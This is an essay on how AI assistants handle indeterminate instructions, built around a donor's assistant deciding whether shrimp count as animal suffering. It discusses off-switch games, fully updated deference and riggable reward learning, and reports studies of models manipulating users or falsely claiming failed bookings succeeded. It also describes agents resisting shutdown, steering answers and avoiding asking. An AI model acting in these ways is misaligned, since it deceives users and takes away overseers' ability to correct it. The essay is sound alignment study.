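The philosopher Adam Elga devised a puzzle, which Williams discusses, about putting off an indeterminate choice. Alpha is about to enter the Cabinet and can either invest money for Omega's benefit or keep it for a last party. In Elga's version, Alpha can also accept a few dollars to delay the choice by five minutes. Both options will still be open then, so Alpha seems to gain the few dollars without giving anything up.

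Williams counts the extra dollars as 1 point. Alpha chooses at random in such cases and knows this, so waiting gives an equal chance of investing or rejecting, plus the 1 point.

| Option | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha isn't Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | 100 | −100 |
| Reject now | 10 | −90 |
| Wait, then choose at random | 56 | −94 |

Caprice permits only acts that are best on at least one precisification. Waiting isn't best in either column, so Caprice forbids Alpha to wait. Yet whichever option Alpha chooses, waiting first would have earned 1 more point. Williams thinks Alpha should wait, and that a theory of decision can't be right if it implies otherwise.

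The same arithmetic applies to the donor's assistant, although Williams doesn't discuss agents that ask someone else to choose. Suppose it is indeterminate whether shrimp count, and the donor is equally likely to say yes or no. Following the donor's reply is then like following a coin toss. On the narrow precisification, the average of 10 and 0 is 5, which asking reduces to 4. On the broad one, the average of 10 and 100 is 55, which asking reduces to 54.

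| Option | Narrow precisification | Broad precisification |
|---|---|---|
| Fund hens now | 10 | 10 |
| Fund shrimp now | 0 | 100 |
| Ask, then do as the donor says | 4 | 54 |

Asking isn't the best option under either precise reading of the goal. It was worthwhile when the donor already meant one of them, because the reply then matched what the donor meant, but here the donor has no such prior meaning for the reply to match.

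### If somebody else makes the later choice

Williams suggests four ways to justify waiting. Williams designed them all for Alpha, who will make the later choice personally, whereas the assistant is leaving that choice to the donor.

The simplest suggestion is that Alpha can decide now what to do in five minutes. Waiting and then investing is worth 101 if Alpha is Omega, and waiting and then rejecting is worth −89 if not. Each is the best option in its column. Williams thinks this suggestion may be right for a five-minute delay. It doesn't work in general, because waiting might be worthwhile only if something far-fetched happens, such as a special vote at the United Nations, and nobody can plan for every such event. The assistant can't use it even for a short delay, because it doesn't control the reply and so can't plan to ask and be told "shrimp". Williams notes that a bad darts player has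 the same problem with the option "take the bet and hit the bullseye".

Alternatively, we can think of each precisification as having its own best plan for every situation Alpha might face. Alpha needn't work these plans out, and only has to avoid acts that fit none of them. Since both plans begin with waiting, Alpha should wait. Williams thinks this view is stable but has a drawback, because people explain what they do by their beliefs and desires, not by whether their actions fit an enormous plan. The view would help the assistant only if the assistant and the donor counted as a single agent with a shared plan. Perhaps some close partners do, but this donor has never thought about shrimp and so has no plan about them to share.

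Alpha could also calculate the value of waiting by assuming, for each precisification, that the later choice will be the best one on that precisification. Waiting is then worth 101 or −89, as before. Williams admits that this looks ad hoc, because Alpha knows the chances are even, and would defend it only as a shortcut to the results of the complete plans. For the assistant, it would mean assuming that the donor will say yes if shrimp count and no if they don't. That treats the donor as an expert on a question that has no answer.

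Mind-making gives that assumption a better basis. Decision theorists usually assume that people expect to stay rational. If it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, it may also be indeterminate what Alpha can rationally believe. Investing is rational on the precisification where Alpha is Omega, so someone who expects to be rational will expect to invest on that precisification and to reject on the other. Of the suggestions, this one transfers best to the donor, since we often assume that the people we deal with are rational too. But it is a stretch, because the assistant would have to trust another person's groundless judgment to be correct on every precisification, while knowing that the donor is as likely to say one thing as the other.

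Even then, the assistant shouldn't ask. If it may assume that the reply will match the precisification, asking is worth 9 on the narrow precisification and 99 on the broad one, 1 point less than the best immediate act in each case. Alpha gains by waiting, whereas the assistant loses a point by asking. So Williams's suggestions could show at most that asking does no harm when it carries no penalty.

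### Asking as a compromise

Asking does avoid the worst result on each precisification. It is worth 4 where funding shrimp is worth nothing, and 54 where funding hens is worth 10. Williams's theory doesn't allow such compromises, but Bales argues in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* (2017) that the theory needs repair anyway.

In Bales's example, Alice enters the Cabinet and After-Alice comes out. Alice can arrange for After-Alice to receive $20,000, receive $1, or watch Alice's brother receive $100,000. Alice hates her brother, but feels a strong sense of family duty whenever she has to watch. If After-Alice is Alice, the $100,000 for her brother is best and the $1 is worst. If After-Alice is somebody else, Alice doesn't care how much After-Alice gets, so $1 and $20,000 are tied for best. Williams's test therefore allows Alice to choose the $1, which is absurd because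 $20,000 is better on one precisification and no worse on the other. Bales would rule out any option that has an alternative like this.

That repair doesn't settle whether compromises are allowed, and Bales takes no position. If we allow only options that are best on some precisification, the assistant mustn't ask. If we allow every option that survives the repair, it may ask, because asking is better than choosing shrimp on the narrow precisification and better than choosing hens on the broad one. But this second rule allows too much. It would let Bertha, who is also about to enter the Cabinet, turn down $100 now so that she and the woman who comes out can have $50.01 each. If they are the same person, Bertha gains two cents, and if they aren't, she loses almost $50.

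For people who want to allow only sensible compromises, Bales suggests adding up each option's values across the precisifications. The totals are 20 for hens, 100 for shrimp and 58 for asking, so the assistant should fund shrimp without asking the donor. A different scale could put hens first, but it couldn't put asking first. When the donor is equally likely to give either answer, the total for asking is the average of the other two totals, minus 1 point on each precisification for the question, so it is always below the larger of the two.

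### When the reply changes the standard

All of these calculations use standards that were in place before the donor answered. But if the donor says that shrimp count, that is what the instruction now means, at least in this conversation. The assistant then funds shrimp, and we should judge it by the broad standard. If the donor says no, the assistant funds hens and we should judge it by the narrow one. Either way, it has done what the instruction requires. An assistant that funds shrimp without asking has done something that is right by the broad standard but wrong by the narrow one.

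In the later work *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams compares someone who makes an arbitrary judgment call to an unreliable coffee machine, which can still sometimes make great coffee. The assistant can avoid making such a call by asking the donor to make it instead. The donor's judgment is no better grounded, but it settles what the donor's own instruction means, which the assistant's judgment can't do unless the donor accepts it.

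I think this is the best of the replies that appeal to the goal itself, but it builds something into the goal.

The assistant must aim to carry out the instruction as the donor has clarified it. If it aimed only to reduce suffering under the narrow definition, it would gain nothing when the donor adopted the broad one. It also cannot treat a score of 99 under the broad definition as a bigger success than a score of 9 under the narrow one, because the two scores measure different things.

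### A right to decide

The donor may also have a right to decide, whatever the numbers are, because the money and the instruction are the donor's. If so, an assistant that doesn't ask wrongs the donor, even if it funds the project the donor would have picked.

One could add this to the table as a bonus for letting the donor decide. If the reply is as good as a coin flip, asking is best on the narrow precisification only if the bonus is more than 6 points, and on the broad one only if it is more than 46. If the shrimp project were worth 1,000 on the broad precisification, the bonus would have to be more than 496. A fixed bonus therefore becomes too small to make asking the best option as the stakes rise, which is when asking the donor seems most important.

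*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a design without this weakness. The design ranks the machine's aims, with deference above the task, and weights them so that no success at the task can make up for failing a higher-ranked aim. The paper is about shutdown and human control, not about what words mean, but an assistant could rank the donor's right to decide in the same way. It would then need to know which decisions belong to the donor, or it would never stop asking. Most donors would want a say in whether a large gift goes to shrimp, but very few would want to choose the payment form.

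### Assistance games and the off switch

The best-known argument for machines that defer to people is based on information rather than rights. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and learns from what the person does. In the version in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), they take turns, and the machine sees each of the person's actions before choosing its own. Researchers dropped the earlier name, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), because "cooperative" has another meaning in game theory, according to *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that AssistanceZero, a system based on this idea, gave effective help in the building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

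The off-switch game is a simple assistance game about deference. The machine can act, switch itself off, or defer by announcing its plan and letting the person stop it. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the person, and only the person knows which. Acting is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 5 on average, because the person will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. If the machine becomes certain that the plan is worth 10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so it has no reason to prefer deferring.

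The machine may even have a reason not to defer, because people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. If the plan is equally likely to be good or bad, deferring is still the best option, with an expected value of 3.2. Once the machine is 90% sure that the plan is good, acting has an expected value of 8.2, compared with about 7 for deferring. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more generally that the case for deference weakens if the person is irrational or the machine is overconfident.

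*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states another condition: the machine has to believe that people know the reward function. The donor can't know whether shrimp count if nothing settles it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the broader point that a machine can be unsure which reward function someone has without considering that they might not have one. Some researchers have begun to relax the assumption that people have a reward function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for example, models people's preferences as incomplete, meaning that people don't rank every pair of options.

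### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that a machine which defers only because it is uncertain will eventually stop deferring. This is called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with a machine that assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples.

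A machine has three theories about what people want it to make. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch, so blue must be wrong. If the machine now guesses between the other two theories, it has a 50% chance of being right, and if it makes some of each, it gets half the possible value. Letting the programmer switch it off is the best choice if people would then achieve more than half the possible value by pursuing what they really want. If a million theories were left instead of two, people would have to achieve only a tiny fraction of that value.

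But the machine could also refuse to be switched off, find out which theory is right, and then act on it, which it would calculate to be better than every other option. Yudkowsky adds that a machine can predict this, so it has a reason to protect itself now, while it is still uncertain. It also doesn't have to be certain before it stops deferring. It stops looking for evidence when it doesn't expect to find any more that is worth the effort, and then does whatever is best on average across the remaining theories.

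An assistant that mistook the shrimp question for an ordinary unknown would do this. No evidence would settle the question, so it would average the two columns and fund shrimp without asking.

### Is the trouble only a bad prior?

Ivan Vendrov argues that the problem of fully updated deference is a mixture of two others, a faulty prior and mistaken beliefs. In examples of the problem, the machine's prior gives no probability to what people actually want, so no amount of learning could lead it there. Suppose instead that the true reward function is among those the machine considers, and it refuses to be switched off because it thinks that would be bad for people. Refusing serves them unless the machine is mistaken, which can happen even to a very capable one. A bug in its code could be the cause, but bugs are a problem for almost any approach to alignment. Vendrov is more concerned that developers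 will select for effective action over accurate belief, but thinks this has little to do with fully updated deference. Vendrov doesn't claim that assistance games will work, and accepts that reasoning with a broad enough prior may be intractable.

Other defenders see nothing wrong with a helpful machine that sometimes refuses to be switched off. They compare it to loving parents, who wouldn't grant a toddler's wish, made during a tantrum, that they were dead.

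Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gave Yudkowsky a reply similar to Vendrov's, and the blog post reproduces it. Russell thinks a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out everything else from the start. If its goal were very slightly wrong, and people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than on their own. He also points out that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the machine should let people veto that too, unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

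Yudkowsky replied that every learning rule anyone knows how to state would end up far from what people value. If somebody did find the right rule, we could safely leave the resulting machine in charge, but it still would not let us switch it off. The post concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Vendrov that setting the bad prior aside misses why people worry about deference. Many researchers expect the prior to be wrong, or expect human behavior to provide too little evidence to identify human values. They want machines that accept correction so that they don't have to solve that problem first. Yudkowsky's argument shows that uncertainty doesn't let them avoid the problem, because once the machine has taken in all the evidence, everything depends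 on whether its learning procedure was right. Christiano allows for some optimism if machines are still far from that point, or if cognitive science can keep up with AI, which is how he understands Russell's view.

Christiano's argument seems stronger. Vendrov correctly identifies the fault, but a machine with that fault is the one we would most want to correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives examples in which a machine with an imperfect reward model disobeys a shutdown command and causes large losses. In the donor's case, a better prior wouldn't help, because neither precisification is the true one until the donor decides. Until then, the designers have no true reward function to add to the list.

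Some designs make a machine defer to people regardless of what it has left to learn. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to alter any goal so that a machine pursuing it will accept being shut down. *The Veto Variable* mentions a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for machines that have no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time. Either kind of machine should let the donor stop it from funding shrimp. But neither design gives the machine a reason to ask beforehand, so the donor might not hear about a payment in time to stop it.

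### Can a prediction replace the donor's answer?

Suppose the assistant has read years of the donor's letters and is sure the donor would say that shrimp count. Russell accepts that a machine that is certain what someone will decide is indifferent between asking and acting. If asking has any drawback, the machine should act. This is reasonable if the donor already had a view about shrimp, just as a friend who knows how you take your coffee doesn't need to ask.

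If the donor has no view yet, there may be no single answer to predict. The donor might say yes after reading about shrimp nerves, and no after hearing how many hens the money could help. An assistant that predicts instead of asking has to choose which of these cases to imagine, and so makes the decision it was supposed to leave to the donor.

Even if the donor would make the same decision in every version of the conversation, they haven't made it yet. Similarly, someone who would accept a marriage proposal isn't engaged until they accept one. Chang likewise holds that a machine can predict your commitments but can't make them for you.

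If the assistant funds shrimp based on a prediction, the donor hasn't ruled out any way of making the goal precise, just like a donor who lets a coin decide. So they could still fall into the trap of swapping the shrimp project for the smaller hen project. The donor can avoid the trap by adopting the assistant's choice as their own, but only if the assistant tells them about it.

People who think only results matter will say the donor has lost nothing if the prediction is right and nobody offers a swap. That is hard to refute, and most donors would probably feel that way about small gifts. A donor can also tell the assistant in advance to do whatever it thinks they would have said. That is a decision too, and it lets the assistant rely on its predictions. But the assistant can't just predict that the donor would have given this permission, because by that reasoning it would never need permission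 for anything.

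## How could an agent steer the answer it gets?

An assistant that asks the donor about shrimp also chooses how to ask, and it may gain more from one answer than from the other. Suppose its developers score it by whichever precise meaning of the goal the donor finally adopts. If the donor says "broad", the assistant funds shrimp and scores 100. If the donor says "narrow", it funds hens and scores 10. Asking takes 1 point off either score. If both answers are equally likely, the assistant averages 54 points with a neutral question. It would score 99 if it could guarantee the answer "broad", so it gains by steering the donor as long as doing so takes fewer than 45 points off its score. Partial influence also helps, since raising the chance of "broad" from 50% to 60% adds 9 points to the average.

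The assistant can steer the donor this way without caring about shrimp, because it gains from being scored on the goal that is easier to score well on. The direction of the steering depends on the units. If someone divided the broad column by a hundred, "broad" would be worth 1 point while "narrow" would still be worth 10, and the same assistant would steer the donor towards hens.

These averages did no harm when the donor already meant one thing or the other, because the assistant couldn't change which one the donor meant. They become a problem when the donor's reply sets the standard and the assistant can influence that reply.

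### When an agent can rig what it learns

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their goal while they are pursuing it. A history is everything the agent has done and observed. A learning process is a rule that takes a complete history and gives a probability to each reward function. For example, "adopt whatever the donor says" gives the broad reward function a probability of 1 after any history in which the donor says "broad". The agent picks the policy $\pi$, a plan for what to do in each situation, with the highest value:

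$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R(h)$$

Here $P(h \mid \pi)$ is the probability of history $h$ under policy $\pi$, and $R(h)$ is that history's score under reward function $R$. The agent can raise this value by doing better on a given reward function, or by making itself more likely to learn an easy one.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control:

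$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Each $\mu$ is a way the world might be, including what the donor might already have meant. The agent's actions can help it find out which world it is in, but they can't change that world's reward function.

A process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. This condition is weaker than uninfluenceability. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

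Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who can't decide between becoming a banker, which is worth 10, and becoming a doctor, which is worth 1. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names.

| What the child believes | Learning process | What the choice of parent does |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Nothing, because both would give the same answer |
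| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | May change the answer, but the child can't predict how |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | Decides the answer |

When all four combinations of answers are possible, the mother might say banker and the father doctor. In that family, the child becomes a banker by asking the mother and a doctor by asking the father, so the facts about the family don't determine the career. The process is still unriggable, because the child has an even chance of either answer from either parent.

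The child follows the same rule in every row, and only the beliefs differ. So an assistant that works for someone over a long time may become able to rig a process that it couldn't rig before, as it gets better at predicting that person.

Two ways of putting the question to the donor can play the same role as the two parents. If the assistant knows that the donor would say yes after hearing facts about shrimp nerves and no after hearing facts about hens, it settles the answer by choosing which facts to mention. If the donor would give the same answer to every version of the question, the process is uninfluenceable, even if the donor had never thought about shrimp before. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, and a donor who can still change their mind can modify the process in this way.

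### Paying for the preferred answer

A riggable process can lead an agent to do worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and there is now a 1-point penalty for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because being a banker is worth 9 points after the penalty and being a doctor is worth only 1. If the child had asked the father and then done exactly the same things, the child would have scored one point more on both reward functions.

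The donor's assistant can make the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose it gives up 44 points to steer the answer and 1 to ask, hears "broad" and funds shrimp. It scores 55, which is more than the 54 it would expect from a neutral question. It is also more than the 50 it would expect from funding shrimp without asking, while both precisifications still count equally. But funding shrimp without asking would have scored 100 on the broad precisification and 0 on the narrow one, whereas steering first scores 55 and −45, which is 45 points lower on each for the same action.

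Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice when it follows its best policy. With a riggable process, there is always a way to swap the reward functions for others that would lead the agent to make one. So a riggable process may do no visible harm with one set of goals but cause trouble with another.

### A needless trip, a refusal and the nearer parent

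The researchers turned the career example into a simulation on a grid of 12 squares. The father is one step from the agent's starting point, and the mother is two steps away in the other direction. Money, worth 10 to a banker, is one step north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one step south. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent adopts the career named by the first parent it asks, and if it asks neither, it gives both careers equal weight.

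They trained this agent by trial and error and compared it with a second agent, for which the correct career is whatever the mother would say if asked, even if nobody asks her. The table scores both agents by the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Ordinary agent | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
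| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the mother always answers "banker", so the agent learns nothing from the trip. It goes anyway because its goal changes only when it hears her answer.

In the second case, the agent avoids asking because the answer would lower the score it can get. As long as it asks nobody, half of its goal is still to be a banker, so it values the money at 4.9 after one step. Either parent would tell it to be a doctor, and its highest possible score would then be less than 1.

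*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a starker version, named after a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks it equally likely that its goal should be baking cakes or causing deaths, and it can make either one cake or three deaths. It predicts that if it asks, it will be told that cake is right. Asking is then worth 1, while causing three deaths without asking is worth half of 3, or 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The donor's assistant wouldn't ask either if it foresaw the answer "narrow", because asking would leave it with 9 points, while funding shrimp without asking would be worth 50.

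In the third row of the table, the agent asks the father because he is nearer, not to get a particular answer. When the parents disagree, which happens half the time, it ends up with the wrong career by the mother's standard. An assistant could similarly ask whichever member of a charity's board replies fastest.

The low scores in the second and third rows depend on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as correct. Nobody has said which way of asking about shrimp is correct, so the donor's case has no such score. But the needless trip was worse than going straight to the money under both reward functions.

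### Losing at chess on purpose

Unriggable processes can also go badly wrong. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. Its goal is normally for its own side to win, but before the toss it can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half whether it swaps or not, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

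Armstrong's 2015 paper points out that an agent can keep the overall odds even while controlling which goal it gets in which circumstances, so checking the average odds is not enough. The paper adds a stricter requirement that no action should change the expected odds of each goal given any fact. The chess agent fails this test because, given that it plays white, the swap changes its goal completely.

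Suppose shrimp projects are cheap in some months and hen projects in others. The donor's assistant could word its questions so that the donor answers "broad" when shrimp projects are cheap and "narrow" when hen projects are. If both kinds of month are equally common, the donor's answers would still split evenly over the year, and anyone who checked only how often the donor gave each answer would find nothing wrong.

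Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has the same expected result as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. This is only partly reassuring, because the equivalent process may use strange goals. For the child who considers all four combinations equally likely, the equivalent goal when both parents would say banker is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, which neither parent asked for.

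### The choices open to a questioner

A real assistant has many more choices than which parent to visit. If the gift comes from a couple, it can ask whichever of them never eats seafood. Armstrong points out that an agent could also wait to ask until someone is tired or particularly alert. It could use a word in a slightly different sense from the person answering, ask leading questions, or choose hypothetical cases that tend to produce the reply it wants. People react differently to diverting a train with a lever and to pushing someone in front of it, although the cases are formally similar. An agent that learns a general rule from examples could pick the version that leads to the rule it wants.

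The assistant could also steer the answer through the order of its questions. It could ask about fish and crabs before shrimp, so that excluding shrimp would seem inconsistent, or mention a large number first, as in the anchoring studies. It could offer three shrimp projects and one hen project, and leave out the option of dividing the money. It could write, "I'll include shrimp unless you object by Friday," which would treat silence as consent. If it expects an unwelcome answer, it could decide that the matter is too small to ask about.

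Armstrong suggests that, at the extreme, an agent could bribe or threaten the person, or take over the communication channel and write the answers itself. Armstrong and colleagues mention a milder case, in which an algorithm nominally asks a user for a password. It earns a reward when the user enters the right one, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

Most of these choices are unavoidable, since even an honest assistant has to decide whom to ask, when, in what words and in what order. It is therefore hard to tell from a single question about shrimp whether the assistant was steering. It would be stronger evidence of steering if the wording changed whenever a different answer began to benefit the assistant.

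### Do AI systems change what people say they want?

An agent can steer people's answers only if those answers can change, and the clearest evidence that they can comes from writing assistants that researchers deliberately biased. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces the abstract of two experiments, published in March 2026, in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. In a survey afterwards, their stated attitudes had shifted towards the AI's position. Scientific American reported that this happened even to people who used none of the suggested text, and that participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own thinking.

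In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant supplied the ideas they judged. This suggests one way an agent might steer the answer it gets. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, but its account fits clarification queries well, because a donor can sincerely agree with an option and never think of the one the assistant left out.

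An AI system can also move people's answers without being told to favour a position. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai had 200 American adults advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Three quarters of them first discussed one dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told the models to help people think and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations instead.

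After writing their advice, everyone rated from 1 to 6 how well descriptions of a person's values matched their own. Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a model shifted towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from giving more weight to values such as success and power. All three models moved people in much the same direction, and people's ratings of a model didn't predict how far they moved.

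The difference had almost vanished by the next dilemma, which people handled without AI. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time may have caused some of the shift. Even a temporary effect could still matter to a donor, because an assistant can ask its question right after the conversation and act on the answer immediately. Some effects last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot prompted to change people's moral judgments had an effect for two weeks, while neutral chats had none.

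Longer use can also change how people feel about the AI system. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to an AI every day for 28 days, and the share who preferred AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The share rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to personal conversations and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned to impersonal ones. Some participants may have discovered that they liked discussing personal issues with an AI, so the increase isn't clear evidence of steering.

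### Manipulative language and its effects

Looking for manipulative language might be one way to catch steering. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of shifting their view in one direction, or read cards slanted towards one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In another, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

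In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on three of the four measures, which included changes of view and willingness to sign a petition. The researchers found no significant difference in influence between the two versions, although the instructed one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often.

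The results varied by subject. On investments, the explicitly manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards. On supplements, the version with only a hidden goal was worse at this than the cards. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent influences people. An assistant that politely mentions only the facts about shrimp nerves might use none of these tactics and still get the answer it is steering towards.

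### What answering a question does to scrutiny

Few experiments isolate the effect of clarifying questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed within a week. Half answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the assistant's plan, and the others saw a plan immediately. Each person received three plans, two of which each broke one stated requirement, for instance by scheduling the installation two weeks away.

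| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Part of the increase in acceptance is reasonable, since the plans followed the preferences people had just given. But people were also worse at noticing mistakes in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of plans with such a mistake, and 43% of plans with a mistake elsewhere. Someone who had just said they would fit the lock themselves might see that the plan respected this and overlook a mistake in the delivery date.

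Zheng and colleagues measured how closely people checked the assistant's work, not whether the questions changed their preferences. An assistant could steer a donation without changing the donor's preferences. It could ask a sincere question about shrimp, follow the answer faithfully, and get less scrutiny of how much money it sends or which charity receives it.

None of these experiments tested whether a clarifying question changes what people think their own instruction means. The study of open-ended questions by Li, Tamkin and colleagues came close, and found no overall shift in people's judgments. A single, plainly worded question may have little effect, but an assistant that talks to the donor for weeks and chooses every example has many more opportunities to influence them.

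### Learning to steer from users' approval

Whether an agent has a reason to steer the user's answer depends partly on how its developers train it. CIGAsk, for example, rewards a question for helping to predict a stored correct answer. No question can change that answer, so the model gains nothing by talking the simulated user into wanting something else. If developers instead reward a model whenever the user ends up satisfied, the model can do well by changing what would satisfy the user.

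In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A user who then decided not to travel would have no reason to complain about the failed booking. When the researchers filtered out training conversations that another model judged harmful, the model stopped lying about bookings but cast doubt on the trip more often.

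The model couldn't deliver what the user had asked for, and learned to steer the user towards wanting something it could deliver. The donor's assistant might do something similar.

In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users would reward a model for encouraging harmful behavior, such as drug use. The model learned to recognize these users from their background and encouraged the behavior, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language hardly changed. Similarly, a check of how an assistant questions the average donor about an unclear goal could miss the few donors it had learned to steer.

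These were small models from 2024, and one of the tasks used a deliberately unrealistic model of users. The researchers didn't train on real people, partly for ethical reasons. The results show that ordinary training can lead models to act on this incentive when the feedback is exploitable, but not how often companies' current assistants do so.

### Incentive, effect and intent

None of this necessarily means that AI systems want to manipulate people. An agent can have an incentive to steer people's answers and never act on it, perhaps because it hasn't found a way. It can also change their answers with nothing to gain, as the models seem to have done in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a language model may pick up manipulative behavior by imitating its training text, which includes novels full of it. A slanted question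 about shrimp, for example, might come from imitating fundraising letters.

Intent is harder to show than an incentive or an effect. The agent in the career gridworld could be in only 36 situations, one for each combination of 12 locations and three states of belief about its goal. It avoided its parents because that route had scored higher in trial and error, and it had no model of what either parent was thinking. To show intent, researchers would need evidence that an agent predicted how its words would affect someone and chose them for that reason.

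Williams and colleagues looked for evidence of intent by giving a trained model space to reason before it replied. In its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive users for their own supposed benefit. This would be evidence of intent if the reasoning produced the replies, but a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers suspected that training had taught this model to rationalize whatever earned a reward, and they drew no firm conclusion.

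## What could stop an agent from steering the answer?

An assistant has an incentive to steer the donor if its score depends on the donor's answer and it can influence that answer. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove this incentive. Most work if the donor already meant something definite by "animal suffering", but have problems if the donor's reply itself settles whether shrimp count.

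### What the donor would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and explain the idea with an envelope. Suppose we tell an agent to maximize the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can find out what the function is but can't change it. If we tell it to maximize the function that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write one that is easy to maximize and put it in. If we tell it to maximize the function that would have been there in an hour had we never turned the agent on, it could still put in its own, but doing so wouldn't reveal anything about what would otherwise have been in the envelope.

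This method is called counterfactual learning. Designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$, such as "stay switched off", and the agent's goal is whatever it would have learned by following that policy:

$$P_0(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h)$$

For each possible world $\mu$, the agent works out which histories $h$ the default policy would produce, and which reward function $R$ the original learning process would pick after each one. The agent's actual behavior doesn't appear in the formula, so it can't affect the result. The comparison agent in the career gridworld worked this way, and its default policy was to walk straight to the mother.

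By default, the donor's assistant could send one plainly worded question and fund nothing until the donor replies. If the donor already meant the narrow sense, they would say so. Talking them into saying "broad" wouldn't change the assistant's goal, and would spoil its best evidence of what that goal is. Asking the plain question is still worthwhile because, at even odds, it raises the assistant's average from 50 to 54.

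But suppose the donor has no view yet, and would say yes after reading about shrimp nerves and no after reading about hens. Whoever writes the default question then decides the answer by choosing which facts to include. Similarly, the mother's answer counted as correct in the gridworld only because the researchers made visiting her the default.

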